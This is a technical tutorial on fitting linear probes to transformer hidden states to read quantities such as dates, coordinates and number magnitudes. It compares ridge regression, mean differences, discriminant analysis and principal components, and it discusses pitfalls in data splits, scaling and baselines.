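# Linear probes for reading a numeric quantity from a transformer's hidden states: ridge regression, linear discriminant analysis, mean differences and principal components

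## Hidden states, linear probes and the directions they find

A linear probe is a statistical model that predicts a quantity from the internal activity of a neural network. In a transformer, the architecture of most large language models, the probe's input is a hidden state, the vector of numbers that represents one token (a word or part of a word) after a given layer. The probe multiplies each number by a weight, sums the products and adds a constant. Researchers fit the weights so that the result is close to a known value, such as the year a person died, and then test the predictions on examples not used for fitting. The weights also form a vector, so they define a direction in the space of hidden states. Many papers treat that direction as the network's representation of the quantity. However, different methods of finding such a direction can give nearly perpendicular results on the same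 data.

Much later work on numeric quantities starts from the example in *Language Models Represent Space and Time* (Gurnee and Tegmark, 2023). Gurnee and Tegmark assembled six sets of names with known coordinates or dates and ran every name through the Llama-2 language models, which have between 7 and 70 billion parameters. At every layer, they saved the hidden state at the name's last token, the first position at which a left-to-right model has processed the whole name. They fitted a separate probe for each layer by ridge regression, a form of least squares that penalises large weights. The table gives their results at 60% of the models' depth, as R² on held-out names, where 1 means perfect prediction. The nonlinear probe is a neural network with 256 neurons.

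| Names | Quantity | Number of names | 7B, linear | 70B, linear | 70B, nonlinear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Places worldwide | Latitude, longitude | 39,585 | 0.881 | 0.911 | 0.926 |
| Places in the US | Latitude, longitude | 29,997 | 0.799 | 0.864 | 0.869 |
| Places in New York City | Latitude, longitude | 19,838 | 0.219 | 0.359 | 0.312 |
| Historical figures | Year of death | 37,539 | 0.785 | 0.835 | 0.839 |
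| Songs, films and books | Release date | 31,321 | 0.788 | 0.885 | 0.884 |
| News headlines | Publication date | 28,389 | 0.564 | 0.746 | 0.739 |

Accuracy rose through about the first half of the layers and then levelled off. The nonlinear probes did little better than the linear ones. Gurnee and Tegmark took this as strong evidence that the models represent space and time linearly, or at least in a form a linear rule can decode.

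A probe could predict latitude well by adding up features for membership in each country, each weighted by that country's latitude. The map would then be in the probe, not the network. To test for this, they refitted the probes with whole countries or centuries left out. Their error measure was the share of other entities whose predictions fell closer to an entity's true location or date than the entity's own prediction did, which is 0.5 at chance. In the 70B model, this error rose from 0.071 to 0.164 for unseen countries, but only from 0.115 to 0.119 for unseen centuries. The date probes therefore generalized much better than the coordinate probes. The names alone also carry much of the information. *World Properties without World Models* (Barenholtz, 2026) recovered coordinates and years of death from the same data at R² of 0.42 to 0.59 using static word vectors, which involve no transformer.

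Gurnee and Tegmark also state that successful decoding does not imply that the model uses what the probe decodes. They found individual neurons whose weights resemble the probe directions. When they fixed one such neuron in the 7B model at different values, the decade that the model predicted for a song, a film and a book changed. This is evidence that the neuron affects the prediction, but it does not show what would happen if the hidden state were changed along the probe's direction.

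### The terms a probe needs

Each layer of a transformer adds its output to a running total called the residual stream, which *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) describes as the central object of the architecture. The hidden state h is the value of the residual stream for one token after one layer. It has d entries, where d is 4,096 in Llama-2-7B and 8,192 in the 70B model. There is no general reason to expect a meaningful property to line up with a single entry, so researchers probe for directions, which can combine many entries.

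The projection of a hidden state h onto a direction v of length one is the number vᵀh = v₁h₁ + v₂h₂ + … + v_d h_d, which measures how far h lies along v. A probe with weight vector w and constant b predicts ŷ = wᵀh + b, so its prediction depends on h only through the projection onto the direction of w, called the readout direction.

The variance of the projections onto v over a collection of names measures how much the hidden states spread out along v. For any v, this variance equals vᵀΣv, where Σ is the d × d covariance matrix of the hidden states. The entry of Σ in row i and column j is the covariance of the i-th and j-th coordinates, so the diagonal entries are the variances of the individual coordinates.

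Held-out R² compares the probe with the laziest possible competitor, a rule that always predicts the mean:

R² = 1 − (sum of squared prediction errors) / (sum of squared deviations from the mean),

with both sums over examples that the fit did not use. A probe that does no better than the mean scores 0, and one that does worse scores below 0. The denominator makes the score depend on the range of the data. An error of fifty years costs little when the dates span three millennia, as Gurnee and Tegmark's figures do, and would sink a probe whose subjects all died in the same century.

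R² says nothing about the network's own use of a direction. For that one has to change the hidden state and watch the output. Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, do so with an interchange intervention on birth years in Llama-2-7B. They take a base prompt about a person born in, say, the 1920s and a source prompt about someone born in the 1980s. In the base run they replace the hidden state's component along v with the component from the source run, which amounts to adding

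Δh = (vᵀh_source − vᵀh_base) v.

The part of the hidden state perpendicular to v stays the same. The prompt ends in "was born in 19", so the next digit gives the decade. If the network relies on v for birth years, the predicted digit should move from 2 towards 8.

### Encoding direction and readout direction

A simple working model shows why a good readout direction need not be the direction in which the network writes the quantity. Suppose that the hidden states obey

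h = μ + a·y + ε,

where y is the quantity measured from its average, μ is the mean hidden state, and a is the encoding direction: when y goes up by one, the hidden state moves by a on average. The term ε is noise from the point of view of the probe. In the case of historical figures it contains occupation, nationality, the spelling of the name and whatever else the hidden state holds. Call this nuisance variation, write Σ_ε for its covariance matrix, and assume for the moment that it is uncorrelated with y.

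Projecting onto a weight vector w gives

wᵀ(h − μ) = (wᵀa)·y + wᵀε.

The probe needs the first term to be large relative to the second. For a w of fixed length, the first term is largest when w points along a. But if the nuisance variation is strong in some direction that is not perpendicular to a, this choice lets a lot of it through. Tilting w away from the noisy direction gives up a little signal and removes more noise. The best compromise maximises the ratio (wᵀa)² / (wᵀΣ_ε w), and the solution is

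w ∝ Σ_ε⁻¹a,

where ∝ means "equal up to a scale factor". Ordinary least squares arrives at the same direction when data are unlimited. The inverse matrix shrinks the weight on directions with much nuisance variation and enlarges it on quiet ones. Only in special cases do w and a coincide, for instance when the nuisance variation is equally strong in every direction.

This point reached language model research from brain imaging. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, warned that researchers were treating large classifier weights as a sign of where in the brain a signal originates. In their simplest counterexample, one measurement channel records the signal plus a heartbeat, and a second records the heartbeat alone. Subtracting the second channel from the first recovers the signal perfectly, so the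 best weights are (1, −1). But the encoding direction is (1, 0), because the second channel contains none of the signal.

In another of their examples, two groups differ by (3, 0) on average, and within each group the channels have variances 1.02 and 0.15 and covariance −0.30. Only the first channel carries the signal. Its correlation with the group label is 0.83, and the second channel's is 0.04. The optimal weights are nevertheless proportional to (1, 2), giving the second channel twice as much weight as the first, and they raise the correlation to 0.92. The readout direction is 63° from the encoding direction.

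Haufe and colleagues also showed how to get back from the weights to the encoding direction. For a single probe the conversion is

a ∝ Σw.

The product Σw gives the covariance of each coordinate of the hidden state with the probe's output, which measures how strongly that coordinate rises and falls with the prediction. A coordinate that the probe uses only to cancel noise does not vary with the prediction once the noise is cancelled, so its entry in Σw is zero. In the example just given, with two groups of equal size, the difference between the groups raises the variance of the first channel from 1.02 to 3.27 in the pooled data. Multiplying the pooled covariance matrix by (1, 2) gives 3.27 − 0.60 = 2.67 for the first channel and −0.30 + 0.30 = 0 for the second, which is the correct direction.

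For a probe fitted by ordinary least squares, Σw is the covariance of the hidden states with y, which one can compute from the data without a probe. With a ridge penalty, the two are not exactly equal. The conversion also carries noise left in the probe's predictions into the estimate of a.

A more serious limit is the assumption that ε and y are uncorrelated. If the early historical figures in a data set are mostly rulers and the late ones mostly scientists, the recovered direction will mix date with occupation. Haufe and colleagues concede that data analysis alone is not enough to determine whether a correlation belongs to the system or comes from the choice of examples, so the problem has to be fixed in the data set.

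In *Navigating Neural Space*, Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022) tested whether the distinction matters inside trained networks. They used image classifiers, where they could establish the true direction. They inserted a timestamp into skin photographs, brightened X-rays of hands and altered body parts of synthetic birds, so that each picture existed with and without the property, and used the difference between the two activations as ground truth. At all 13 convolutional layers of VGG16, the covariance of activations and labels was closer to the true direction than the weights of a linear classifier were, although the classifier weights separated the pictures better. Both results agree with the working model, but the properties were two-valued and the networks were not language models.

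Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store Under the Linear Representation Hypothesis?*, study networks that store many features as a weighted sum of vectors. To read one feature cleanly, a probe must be nearly perpendicular to the other features' encoding directions and overlap somewhat with its own feature's encoding direction. It is otherwise unconstrained, and they construct cases in which the probe is almost perpendicular to its own feature's encoding direction but the readout still works. A small cosine between the two therefore does not prove that either is wrong.

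*Beyond Decodability* (2026) uses other names for the same contrast. It calls the usual mapping from hidden state to property a decoding probe and the reverse mapping, which it adopts from neuroscience, an encoding probe.

### Predicting, intervening and describing geometry

Someone who only wants to predict y should use the readout direction and judge it by held-out R², even if the weights have no clear meaning. But the weights depend on Σ_ε, so a probe fitted to cancel the nuisance variation in one set of prompts may fail on prompts where that variation has a different covariance.

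Changing the quantity requires a direction that the later layers respond to. Under the working model, raising y by δ moves the hidden state by δ·a, and a shift along w would also disturb other properties. For two-valued features, *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems* (Schouten and Bloem, 2025) distinguishes the direction perpendicular to the boundary between two classes, which is used for prediction, from the direction that leads from one member of a matched pair to the other, which is used for intervention. In the paper's idealised setting, the two directions agree if other features are orthogonal to the one of interest and differ otherwise.

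Emneby and colleagues found a large gap between how well a direction predicts birth year and how much intervening along it changes the model's output. Their ordinary least-squares probe had the lowest error of all the directions they compared on the 8,000 prompts used for fitting. When they refitted it on 80% of the prompts, its squared error on the rest was 0.38 for a target with variance 1, or an R² of roughly 0.6. Yet swapping the hidden states' components along this direction between people left the error in the predicted decade at 13.7, the same as with no intervention. A ridge probe, with its penalty chosen for intervention effect, reduced that error to 7.1. Distributed Alignment Search, which trains a direction directly on the outcomes of interventions, reduced it to 6.4. The least-squares direction was 84.7° from this trained direction, and the ridge direction was 26.3° from it. The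 least-squares probe had no effect partly because the hidden states have a variance of only 0.02 along its direction, compared with 3.8 along the ridge direction, so swapping that component between two people hardly changes the hidden state.

Even a well-estimated encoding direction needs such a test, because a describes how hidden states differ between inputs, but later layers may not use that difference. The evidence is encouraging but uneven. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, shifted hidden states of false statements to make LLaMA-2 models label them as true. They used directions fitted on statements about cities. In the 13B model, the difference between the two group means achieved 77% of the full effect, while the weights of a logistic-regression classifier achieved 13%, even though the two had similar classification accuracy. In the 70B model the figures were 58%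 and 55%.

Describing geometry requires still more information, because claims that two quantities share a direction, or that years lie evenly spaced on a line, depend on the positions of the hidden states themselves. Readout weights are a poor guide to those positions. Stretching one coordinate tenfold multiplies the matching entry of a by ten but divides the matching entry of an unpenalised w by ten. The angle between two readout directions therefore reflects the nuisance variation in both data sets as well as the encoding. The working model can't show the shape of the encoding either, since it assumes a straight line. If the hidden states follow a curve as y increases, a gives only an average slope, while the value means (the average hidden state for each distinct value of y) retain the curve.

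The literature often treats these aims as one under the name "linear representation hypothesis". *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) distinguishes three claims: that pairs of inputs differing in a concept share a subspace, that a linear probe can measure the concept, and that adding a vector can change it. Park and colleagues, whose work the survey discusses, unify these claims by choosing a suitable inner product, a rule for measuring lengths and angles. With the ordinary inner product, one claim can hold while another fails, as happened with the birth-year probe.

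Four methods are commonly used to find a direction. Ridge regression fits a readout direction by least squares with a penalty on large weights. The mean-difference method estimates the encoding direction by subtracting the average hidden state for low values of y from the average for high values. Linear discriminant analysis multiplies that difference by the inverse of the within-group covariance matrix, which turns it into a readout direction. Principal component analysis does not use y and finds the perpendicular directions along which the hidden states vary most.

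## Choosing the data, the target scale and the baselines

All four methods work on a matrix of n hidden states, one per example, and all except principal components also need a target value for each row. Building this data set requires choosing the token and layer to probe, the scale for the quantity, and the examples to keep for testing. A poor choice can yield an R² close to 1 that has little to do with the quantity.

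### Token position and layer

A number is complete only at its last token. Zhu, Dai and Sui (2024) showed this in *Language Models Encode the Value of Numbers Linearly*, using addition problems in Llama-2 and Mistral-7B, where every digit is a separate token. Partway through a number such as 12345678, their probes recovered the value of the digits so far (12 at the second digit, 123 at the third), so a probe placed one token too early measures a different number.

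The last token can also reveal part of the answer. About a quarter of the place names in Gurnee and Tegmark's world data ended in a state or province, as in "Dallas County, Iowa". Gurnee and Tegmark changed these to the form "Iowa's Dallas County" so that the probe would not just detect the word "Iowa". Adding a prompt that asked the model for the location or date made little difference to R², while putting ten random tokens before the name lowered it. For headlines, probing a full stop added at the end worked better than probing the last word.

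Results conflict on how long a number remains readable after its last digit. Zhu and colleagues recovered the first number of each addition problem at every later token. Merin (2026), in *Copied, Mixed or Computed?*, trained probes to identify a digit copied from a word problem and tested them on problems with new wording. Accuracy was perfect on the digit's own token but at chance three tokens later. The difference comes from the prompts. On bare questions that differ only in their numbers, such as "What is 247 plus 580?", Merin's probes also identified digits of both numbers at the end of the prompt, with an accuracy of 0.96 to 1.00.

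The hidden states for the word problems also still encoded the digit. Merin made ten copies of each problem that differed only in that digit, then subtracted their average hidden state from each copy's hidden state. At the last prompt token, probes fitted to these differences reached average accuracies of 0.79 to 0.88 in three models and 0.92 to 0.97 in a fourth. Ordinary probes reached 0.12 to 0.27, with chance at 0.10, and even training on 45,000 questions raised this to at most 0.52. A low score at a late token may therefore mean that differences between prompts obscure the quantity.

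Layer numbers also need checking. Barenholtz uses "layer 0" for the token embeddings, before any attention, while Zhu and colleagues use it for the output of the first transformer block. Jiang (2026), in *Refit the Probe*, points out that for the Pythia models, the last entry in the usual software's list of hidden states has already passed through a final normalisation, so it is no longer the residual stream. Someone who probes that entry and then intervenes on the output of the last block is working with two different vectors.

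### The scale of the target

Zhu and colleagues used numbers from two to ten digits long, with 1,000 problems for each length, and fitted the probes to log₂ of the number. The raw values would have been a bad target because squared error on that scale depends almost entirely on the largest numbers. If the numbers are uniformly distributed within each length, a rule that uses only whether a number has ten digits achieves an R² of about 0.79 on the raw values, even though it makes the same prediction for 12 and for 900 million.

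On a logarithmic scale, equal ratios become equal distances. An error of δ in log₂ means the prediction is off by a factor of 2^δ, a relative error of 2^δ − 1. Yuchi, Du and Eisner (2026) report their results as relative errors in *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say*. Their best-known figure, a median error of 2.3%, corresponds to about 0.03 on the log₂ scale.

The choice between a number and its logarithm as the target matters more for some ranges than others. For the years 1900 to 2000, a straight line predicts the logarithm of the year from the year with an R² above 0.9999, so probes for the two targets will be practically the same. For the whole numbers from 1 to 1,000, that R² is only 0.76, so the probes can differ more.

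A third option is to replace each value by its rank. This limits the influence of extreme values but makes the scale depend on the sample. For example, adding more people who died in the nineteenth century stretches that century relative to the others. Keeping the original scale and reporting a rank correlation next to R², as Gurnee and Tegmark did, is often better. In one test, they left out a whole type of work, such as books, when fitting probes for release dates. For the 70B model, the share of other works placed closer to a work's true date than the work itself rose from 0.159 to 0.271, but the rank correlation stayed high, so the probe still put the works in roughly the right order. Gurnee and Tegmark suspect that the probe shifted them all by some amount, because songs, films and books have different typical dates.

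Some quantities can be expressed in more than one set of coordinates. Longitude has a break in the Pacific, where 179° east and 179° west are close together but have nearly opposite values. The blog post *There is a globe in your LLM* avoids this by fitting probes for the x, y and z coordinates of a point on a sphere. With Gurnee and Tegmark's place names and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the average distance between predicted and true points was 535 miles, measured through the Earth. This error is smaller than it would be on the full list, because the post excludes about 7,000 of the 40,000 places whose country the model could not name. Linear probes work reasonably well both for these coordinates and for latitude and longitude, even though the two sets are nonlinearly related, so a successful probe does not prove that the network uses the probe's coordinates.

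### Too few values for the number of dimensions

A probe on a hidden state with 4,096 entries has 4,096 weights and a constant. If there are fewer examples than weights, and no example is a linear combination of the others, the probe can fit any list of targets exactly, even random noise.

In *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations*, Cacioli (2026) put each of 26 numbers between 1 and 1,000 into five sentences and averaged the five hidden states, which left 26 points in 4,096 dimensions. The ridge probe for log magnitude had an R² of 1.0 at every layer, so R² could not be used to choose a layer. With so few points in so many dimensions, the probe would also have had an R² of 1.0 on shuffled numbers.

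Cacioli acknowledged this problem and added other checks. One check computed the direction of greatest variance among the 26 points, which does not depend on the target, and required projections onto it to correlate with log magnitude at above 0.80. Cacioli also intervened at several layers instead of relying on one selected with the probe, and compared the effect with that of ten random directions. These checks make it less likely that the probe's direction is arbitrary, but Cacioli notes that it is still not unique, because many other weight vectors fit 26 points equally well.

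More sentences per number would have added rows to the matrix but solved only part of the problem. A probe can predict perfectly on new sentences even if the hidden state merely has a separate direction for each of the 26 numbers, because it can weight each direction by its number, just as a latitude probe can add up country features. A probe could do the same with 26 colours, each assigned an arbitrary number.

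Merin's copied digits seem to be a case of this kind. When the probe predicted the wrong digit, it was off by 3.8 on average, no better than the 3.7 of random guesses. If the hidden states encoded magnitude, the wrong predictions should have been close to the correct digit. The same method identified a colour word in an irrelevant sentence with an accuracy of at least 0.99. The remedy is to use many distinct values and to test on values that the probe has not seen. This is easy with dates. Gurnee and Tegmark used historical figures whose deaths span about 3,000 years and kept only the 350 most famous from each decade, which prevents recent centuries from dominating the data.

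### Centring and standardising

Centring means subtracting the average hidden state from every row. It has the same effect as giving the probe an unpenalised constant term. Without either, the probe must predict zero for an all-zero hidden state, and its weights must produce the average year, say 1500, from whatever the hidden states have in common.

Standardising goes further and divides each coordinate by its standard deviation. If m_j and σ_j are the mean and standard deviation of coordinate j, the probe works with

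z_j = (h_j − m_j) / σ_j.

Suppose that it learns the weights u_j. Its prediction is

ŷ = Σ u_j z_j + c = Σ (u_j / σ_j) h_j + constant,

so the weight on the original coordinate is w_j = u_j / σ_j. The predictions are identical in both forms, but the division gives large weights to coordinates that barely vary.

Suppose two uncorrelated coordinates have standard deviations of 10 and 0.1, and the probe weights them equally after standardising, with u = (1, 1). The weights on the original coordinates are then w = (0.1, 10). This vector lies within 0.6° of the second axis, although both coordinates contribute equally to the predictions. The variance of the hidden states along w is 0.02, while the mean variance of the two coordinates is 50. Someone who takes w for the direction in which the network stores the quantity will conclude that the quantity is almost entirely in the second coordinate.

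Without a penalty, and with enough data for a unique solution, least squares gives the same final w on standardised data as on the raw hidden states. A ridge penalty on standardised data is proportional to Σ u_j² = Σ σ_j² w_j², so a large weight on a low-variance coordinate adds little to it. On raw data the penalty is proportional to Σ w_j², which favours coordinates with a large variance. Ridge probes in two papers may therefore have different directions only because one was fitted to standardised data and the other to raw data.

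The same division appears in methods with more steps. *Grounding Probes* (2026), which detects false statements in model output, standardises the hidden states, reduces them to principal components and then fits a classifier. These three steps combine into a single weight vector on the raw hidden state, and the last step in computing that vector is again to divide each entry j by σ_j.

Encoding directions transform in the opposite way to probe weights, so a mean difference computed on standardised data must be multiplied by the standard deviations to return it to the original scale. Dividing instead would repeat the scaling that standardisation already applied, leaving each coordinate divided by its standard deviation twice.

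Jiang measured how the mapping can affect an intervention. Most of the probe directions carried tens of times as much variance as a random direction. In one pretrained model, the direction for parity (whether a binary string contains an odd number of ones) carried no more variance on average than a random one, and deleting it changed task accuracy by 0.02%. Deleting a larger set of directions destroyed most of the model's ability to do the task, so the tiny effect did not show that the information was unused. Jiang treats the deletion of a single direction as uninterpretable if that direction has less than three times the variance of a random one. This check takes one line of code and is worth running on any probe fitted to standardised data.

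### Splitting the data and choosing a layer

Held-out R² can overstate a probe's accuracy when related rows land in both the training and test sets. A random split over rows is fine if the rows are unrelated, but often they aren't. *Checkpoint Reload Explains Most of the Measured State Gap* (2026) reports an R² of 0.91 for a probe on a 128-dimensional state and calls the figure optimistic, because overlapping pieces of one sequence could have landed on both sides of the split. Gurnee and Tegmark split songs, films and books by creator, since one artist's songs share a name and a period. For New York data, they kept all buildings of a complex, such as a university, on the same side.

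The claim being tested should determine how the data is split into training and test sets. Showing that a probe reads magnitude and has not memorised individual numbers requires holding out values, along with every sentence that contains them. Showing that it works on new wording requires holding out templates, as Merin did with five groups of question types. For a claim about a map or a timeline, the test set should consist of whole countries or periods left out of training. These splits are all harder than a random one, and a drop in R² shows which kind of similarity between training and test examples the probe was relying on. The means, the standard deviations, any principal components and the ridge penalty must come from the training set alone.

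Choosing a layer is also a form of fitting. In a model with 32 layers, the best of the 32 test scores is higher than the score of a layer chosen in advance, if only by luck. Yuchi and colleagues therefore fitted a probe at each layer, chose the one with the highest R² on separate validation data and reported its score on a third set. Barenholtz split the training set 80/20, chose a layer using the smaller part, refitted the probe at that layer on the whole training set and used the test set once. This was not enough for tests on unseen continents, because the validation data contained places from every continent, so for those tests Barenholtz fixed the layer in advance at 60% of the model's depth.

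Choosing the best layer requires a rule for ties. In one of Jiang's tasks, small networks had to track how deeply brackets were nested, and probes were perfectly accurate at two to four consecutive layers. In one network, the random seed determined which of two tied layers was selected. Deleting the probe's direction lowered relative task accuracy by 12 to 14% at one of these layers and not at all at the other. The tie caused this variation, but averaging over seeds makes it look like instability in the network. Jiang takes the shallowest layer whose probe accuracy is within half a percentage point of the maximum.

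### Digit count and other surface correlates

Even with a clean split, a probe may be reading something correlated with the quantity rather than the quantity itself. For written numbers, the obvious candidate is length in digits. Zhu and colleagues found that at the first layer of Llama-2-7B, numbers of the same length received almost the same prediction, whatever their value. At middle layers, predictions followed the true values closely.

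R² is barely sensitive to this difference. For numbers spread evenly over lengths of two to ten digits, a rule that uses only the length has an R² of about 0.99 on the logarithmic scale, so only a higher R² is evidence that a probe reads more than length. R² among numbers of the same length is more informative, as is the share of predictions within 1% of the true value, which stayed below 50% at every layer in Zhu and colleagues' experiments. They also fitted probes to a random number with as many digits as the numbers in the question. Those probes were consistently worse than the ones for the actual numbers, so the hidden states contain more information than length.

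A baseline should include characters as well as tokens. *Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States* (2026) found that hidden states change abruptly between 9 and 10. In most of the models tested, 10 also takes one more token than 9. But the jump also occurred in Llama, where both take the same number of tokens, so a change in written form is enough to produce it. In Cacioli's narrower set of numbers, digit count explained 8 to 15% of the variance in distances between hidden states, and log magnitude explained 55 to 63%.

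Length matters for other quantities as well. *Verifiable but Not Predictable* (2026) examines how well sentence embeddings predict the number of propositions in a sentence. The token count alone had a rank correlation of 0.81 with the human annotation, higher than two of the three probes. After controlling for length, the token count's correlation fell to about zero, while the probes' correlations remained at 0.40 to 0.49. The raw correlation alone would therefore have made two useful probes look worse than a token count. On pairs of sentences of exactly equal length, the probes picked the right one 67 to 71% of the time, against 50% by chance.

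Some quantities can be computed exactly from their correlates. Bracket depth equals the number of opening brackets so far minus the number of closing ones, as Jiang notes, so any hidden state that contains both counts also contains the depth. Similarly, if a hidden state holds a and b linearly, a probe can add them itself. Merin's baseline for such cases is a probe whose only inputs are the original digits, each coded as a separate category. Only accuracy above this baseline suggests that the network combined the digits.

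### A change of notation

Yuchi and colleagues tested whether a magnitude probe depends on how a number is written. They gave open-weight models with 7 to 8 billion parameters questions of the form "Which is larger, 5.7 × 10² or 580?" and took the hidden state at the last token of each number. They used 8,000 questions for training, 1,600 for validation and 1,600 for testing, with numbers of two to nine digits. The probe was a ridge regression with a penalty of 1, trained to predict log₂ of the number.

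In Mistral-7B, a probe trained on both ordinary decimals and scientific notation had an R² above 0.998. Digit count, or its equivalent in the exponent, would give an R² of roughly 0.99 on such data, so the probe also recovered most of the variation that digit count doesn't explain. But a probe trained only on decimals had an R² of just 0.56 on scientific notation, and one trained only on scientific notation had 0.34 on decimals.

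These numbers have two possible explanations. The model may encode magnitude in a different direction for each notation. If the two directions a₁ and a₂ are perpendicular unit vectors, the weight vector w = a₁ + a₂ gives wᵀa₁ = wᵀa₂ = 1, so the mixed probe works for both notations even though they share no direction. Alternatively, the model may use one common direction, but nothing in decimal-only training data favours that direction over cues that exist only in decimals. Yuchi and colleagues lean towards the second explanation and describe the single-notation probes as underdetermined. The R² values don't distinguish between the two explanations, but they do show that a near-perfect score within one notation is not evidence of a general representation of magnitude.

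Numbers in the text of real scientific papers were harder still to read, and the best Mistral probe had an R² of 0.51 and a median relative error of 19%. Yuchi and colleagues suggest that numbers play many different roles in such text, perhaps in different subspaces. They also regret using a single prompt template for the synthetic questions, and say the probes are overfitted to it.

### Word associations as a baseline for places and dates

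Names come with associations, even though they have no digits to count. Places in one country share a language, institutions and nearby words in text, and people of one century share events and vocabulary. Barenholtz tested how much a probe can read from such associations by replacing Llama-2's hidden states with static word vectors, which record what other words a word tends to occur with. Each word has one vector with 300 entries, and a name's vector is the average of its words' vectors. Barenholtz used the same data, split and ridge regression as Gurnee and Tegmark.

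R² was 0.50 to 0.59 for coordinates and 0.42 to 0.57 for year of death, depending on the set of vectors. With Llama-2, it was 0.88 to 0.91 for coordinates and 0.79 to 0.84 for year of death. Llama-2 is clearly better, but vectors that don't come from a transformer reach more than half of its R².

Averaged word vectors do not distinguish between places or people with the same name, such as Washington, so Barenholtz added entity vectors, which have one entry per Wikipedia article. The table compares them on the 5,984 test places and 4,707 test figures that have an entity vector. The within-group correlations measure how well a probe orders places within a country, or people within a century.

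| Representation | Latitude / longitude, R² | Within country, r | Median error | Year of death, R² | Within century, r | Median error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe word vectors | 0.48 / 0.55 | 0.07 / 0.05 | 3,480 km | 0.54 | 0.04 | 175 years |
| Entity vectors | 0.79 / 0.79 | 0.25 / 0.11 | 2,448 km | 0.80 | 0.14 | 109 years |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.77 / 0.81 | 0.21 / 0.13 | 1,192 km | 0.74 | 0.10 | 124 years |
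| Llama-2-7B | 0.89 / 0.90 | 0.36 / 0.24 | 758 km | 0.82 | 0.12 | 84 years |

Entity vectors close most of the gap in R². They have one advantage in this comparison, because each vector is already tied to a particular place or person, while a transformer has to work out the identity from the name. They also come from Wikipedia, the source of much of the data. But they involve no processing of context.

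The scores in the within-group columns are poor for every representation. This barely affects the overall R² because differences between groups account for nearly all the variance. Predicting the average coordinates of each place's true country gives an R² of 0.96 for latitude and 0.97 for longitude. For year of death, predicting the average year for each person's true century gives an R² that rounds to 1.00. Replacing each of Llama-2's predictions with the average of its predictions for that person's true century would raise its R² from 0.78 to 0.94. The order of people within a century, which one would expect a timeline to capture, contributes almost nothing to the score.

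Barenholtz then left out each of five continents in turn. Every representation did worse than predicting the mean of the omitted places. The pooled R² for latitude and longitude was −0.22 and −0.64 for Llama-2-7B, −0.52 and −0.89 for GloVe, and −0.03 and −0.68 for entity vectors. This test is severe because, with the Americas missing, the training data contain almost no western longitudes; Llama-2's median error there was 152.5°. Gurnee and Tegmark, who left out single countries, found that the probe tended to put them in the right direction from other places but at the wrong distance. They suspect that the model has its own coordinates and that the probe must learn from examples how to convert them into degrees. A negative R² on an unseen continent is compatible both with that idea and with the model having no map.

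The result was different when whole periods were held out. With the years of death divided into five equal-sized blocks and each left out in turn, R² was 0.19 for Llama-2 and 0.11 for Pythia, but negative for all the static vectors tested. The transformers' hidden states therefore carry a weak signal about dates in unseen periods that the associations in the static vectors lack.

A transformer's hidden states also contain finer information about places than an ordinary probe reveals. Barenholtz removed from Llama-2's hidden states everything that a linear rule could predict from country membership. A new probe trained on the remainder had an R² of about zero for absolute position, as expected, but it ordered places within their countries at r = 0.55 for latitude and 0.53 for longitude, compared with 0.35 and 0.23 for the original probe on the same places. Also removing what static vectors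 could predict lowered these correlations only to 0.46 and 0.39. For year of death, the correlation within centuries was 0.13 after the first step and 0.03 after the second. Much of the geographic information within countries is therefore specific to the transformer, but static vectors can predict most of the weak ordering within centuries.

Models larger than Llama-2-7B may do better on these tests. Barenholtz proposes testing names whose associations point to the wrong location or date, to separate knowledge of a place from knowledge of which words tend to appear near its name.

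## Ridge regression

Gurnee and Tegmark, Zhu and colleagues, Yuchi and colleagues and Barenholtz all fitted their probes by ridge regression. This method chooses the weights w and the constant b that minimise

Σ_j (wᵀh_j + b − y_j)² + λ‖w‖².

The sum runs over the n training examples, ‖w‖² is the sum of the squared weights, and λ is the ridge penalty. With centred hidden states and targets, b drops out, and setting the derivative with respect to w to zero gives

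w = (HᵀH + λI)⁻¹Hᵀy,

where H is the n × d matrix with one centred hidden state per row, y is the column of centred targets and I is the identity matrix. With λ = 0 this is ordinary least squares, which has a unique solution only if HᵀH has an inverse. That requires more examples than dimensions. Any positive λ makes the matrix invertible, so ridge also works with 1,000 examples in 4,096 dimensions. In that case the equivalent form w = Hᵀ(HHᵀ + λI)⁻¹y is cheaper, because the matrix to invert is only n × n.

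### The weight on each principal component

The effect of the penalty on the direction of w is easier to see in other coordinates. The principal components of the hidden states are perpendicular directions along which the coordinates are uncorrelated. In these coordinates the cross terms in the squared error vanish, and the problem splits into d separate problems with one weight each. For component i, with z_ij the coordinate of example j, the task is to minimise Σ_j (w_i z_ij − y_j)² + λw_i². The solution is Σ_j z_ij y_j / (Σ_j z_ij² + λ), and dividing top and bottom by n gives

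w_i = c_i / (s_i² + λ/n),

where c_i is the covariance of the coordinate with the target and s_i² is its variance. Emneby and colleagues build their account of probe failure on this formula.

Least squares divides each component's covariance with the target y by the component's variance alone. If component i is unrelated to the target, its covariance with y in a sample of n examples still has a typical size of s_i σ_y/√n, where s_i and σ_y are the standard deviations of the component and the target. Its least-squares weight is then about σ_y/(s_i √n), which grows without limit as s_i shrinks. Its contribution to the predictions is the weight times s_i, or about σ_y/√n, which does not depend on s_i. A low-variance component can therefore dominate the direction of w while hardly changing the probe's predictions.

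A case with two components and 400 examples shows how large this effect can be. The target has variance 1, and the ridge probe uses λ/n = 1.

| Component | Variance | Covariance with target | Least-squares weight | Ridge weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loud, informative | 100 | 5 | 0.05 | 0.0495 |
| Quiet, unrelated | 0.01 | 0.005 (by chance) | 0.5 | 0.005 |

The least-squares direction is 84° from the informative component, and the ridge direction is 6° from it. Yet the useless weight lowers the least-squares probe's R² on new data only from 0.25 to 0.2475. These losses add up when there are thousands of quiet components. Even when the target is pure noise, least squares explains about d/n of its variance on the training data.

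At the other extreme, if λ/n is much larger than every variance, w_i is close to (n/λ)c_i, so the readout direction is close to the direction of covariance with the target. In the working model with uncorrelated nuisance variation, that covariance is proportional to a, so a very large penalty makes the readout direction an estimate of the encoding direction. In a finite sample, a high-variance component unrelated to the target still gets some weight, because its chance covariance with the target is proportional to s_i. A heavily penalised probe therefore picks up noise from the high-variance components, whereas a weakly penalised probe picks it up from the low-variance ones.

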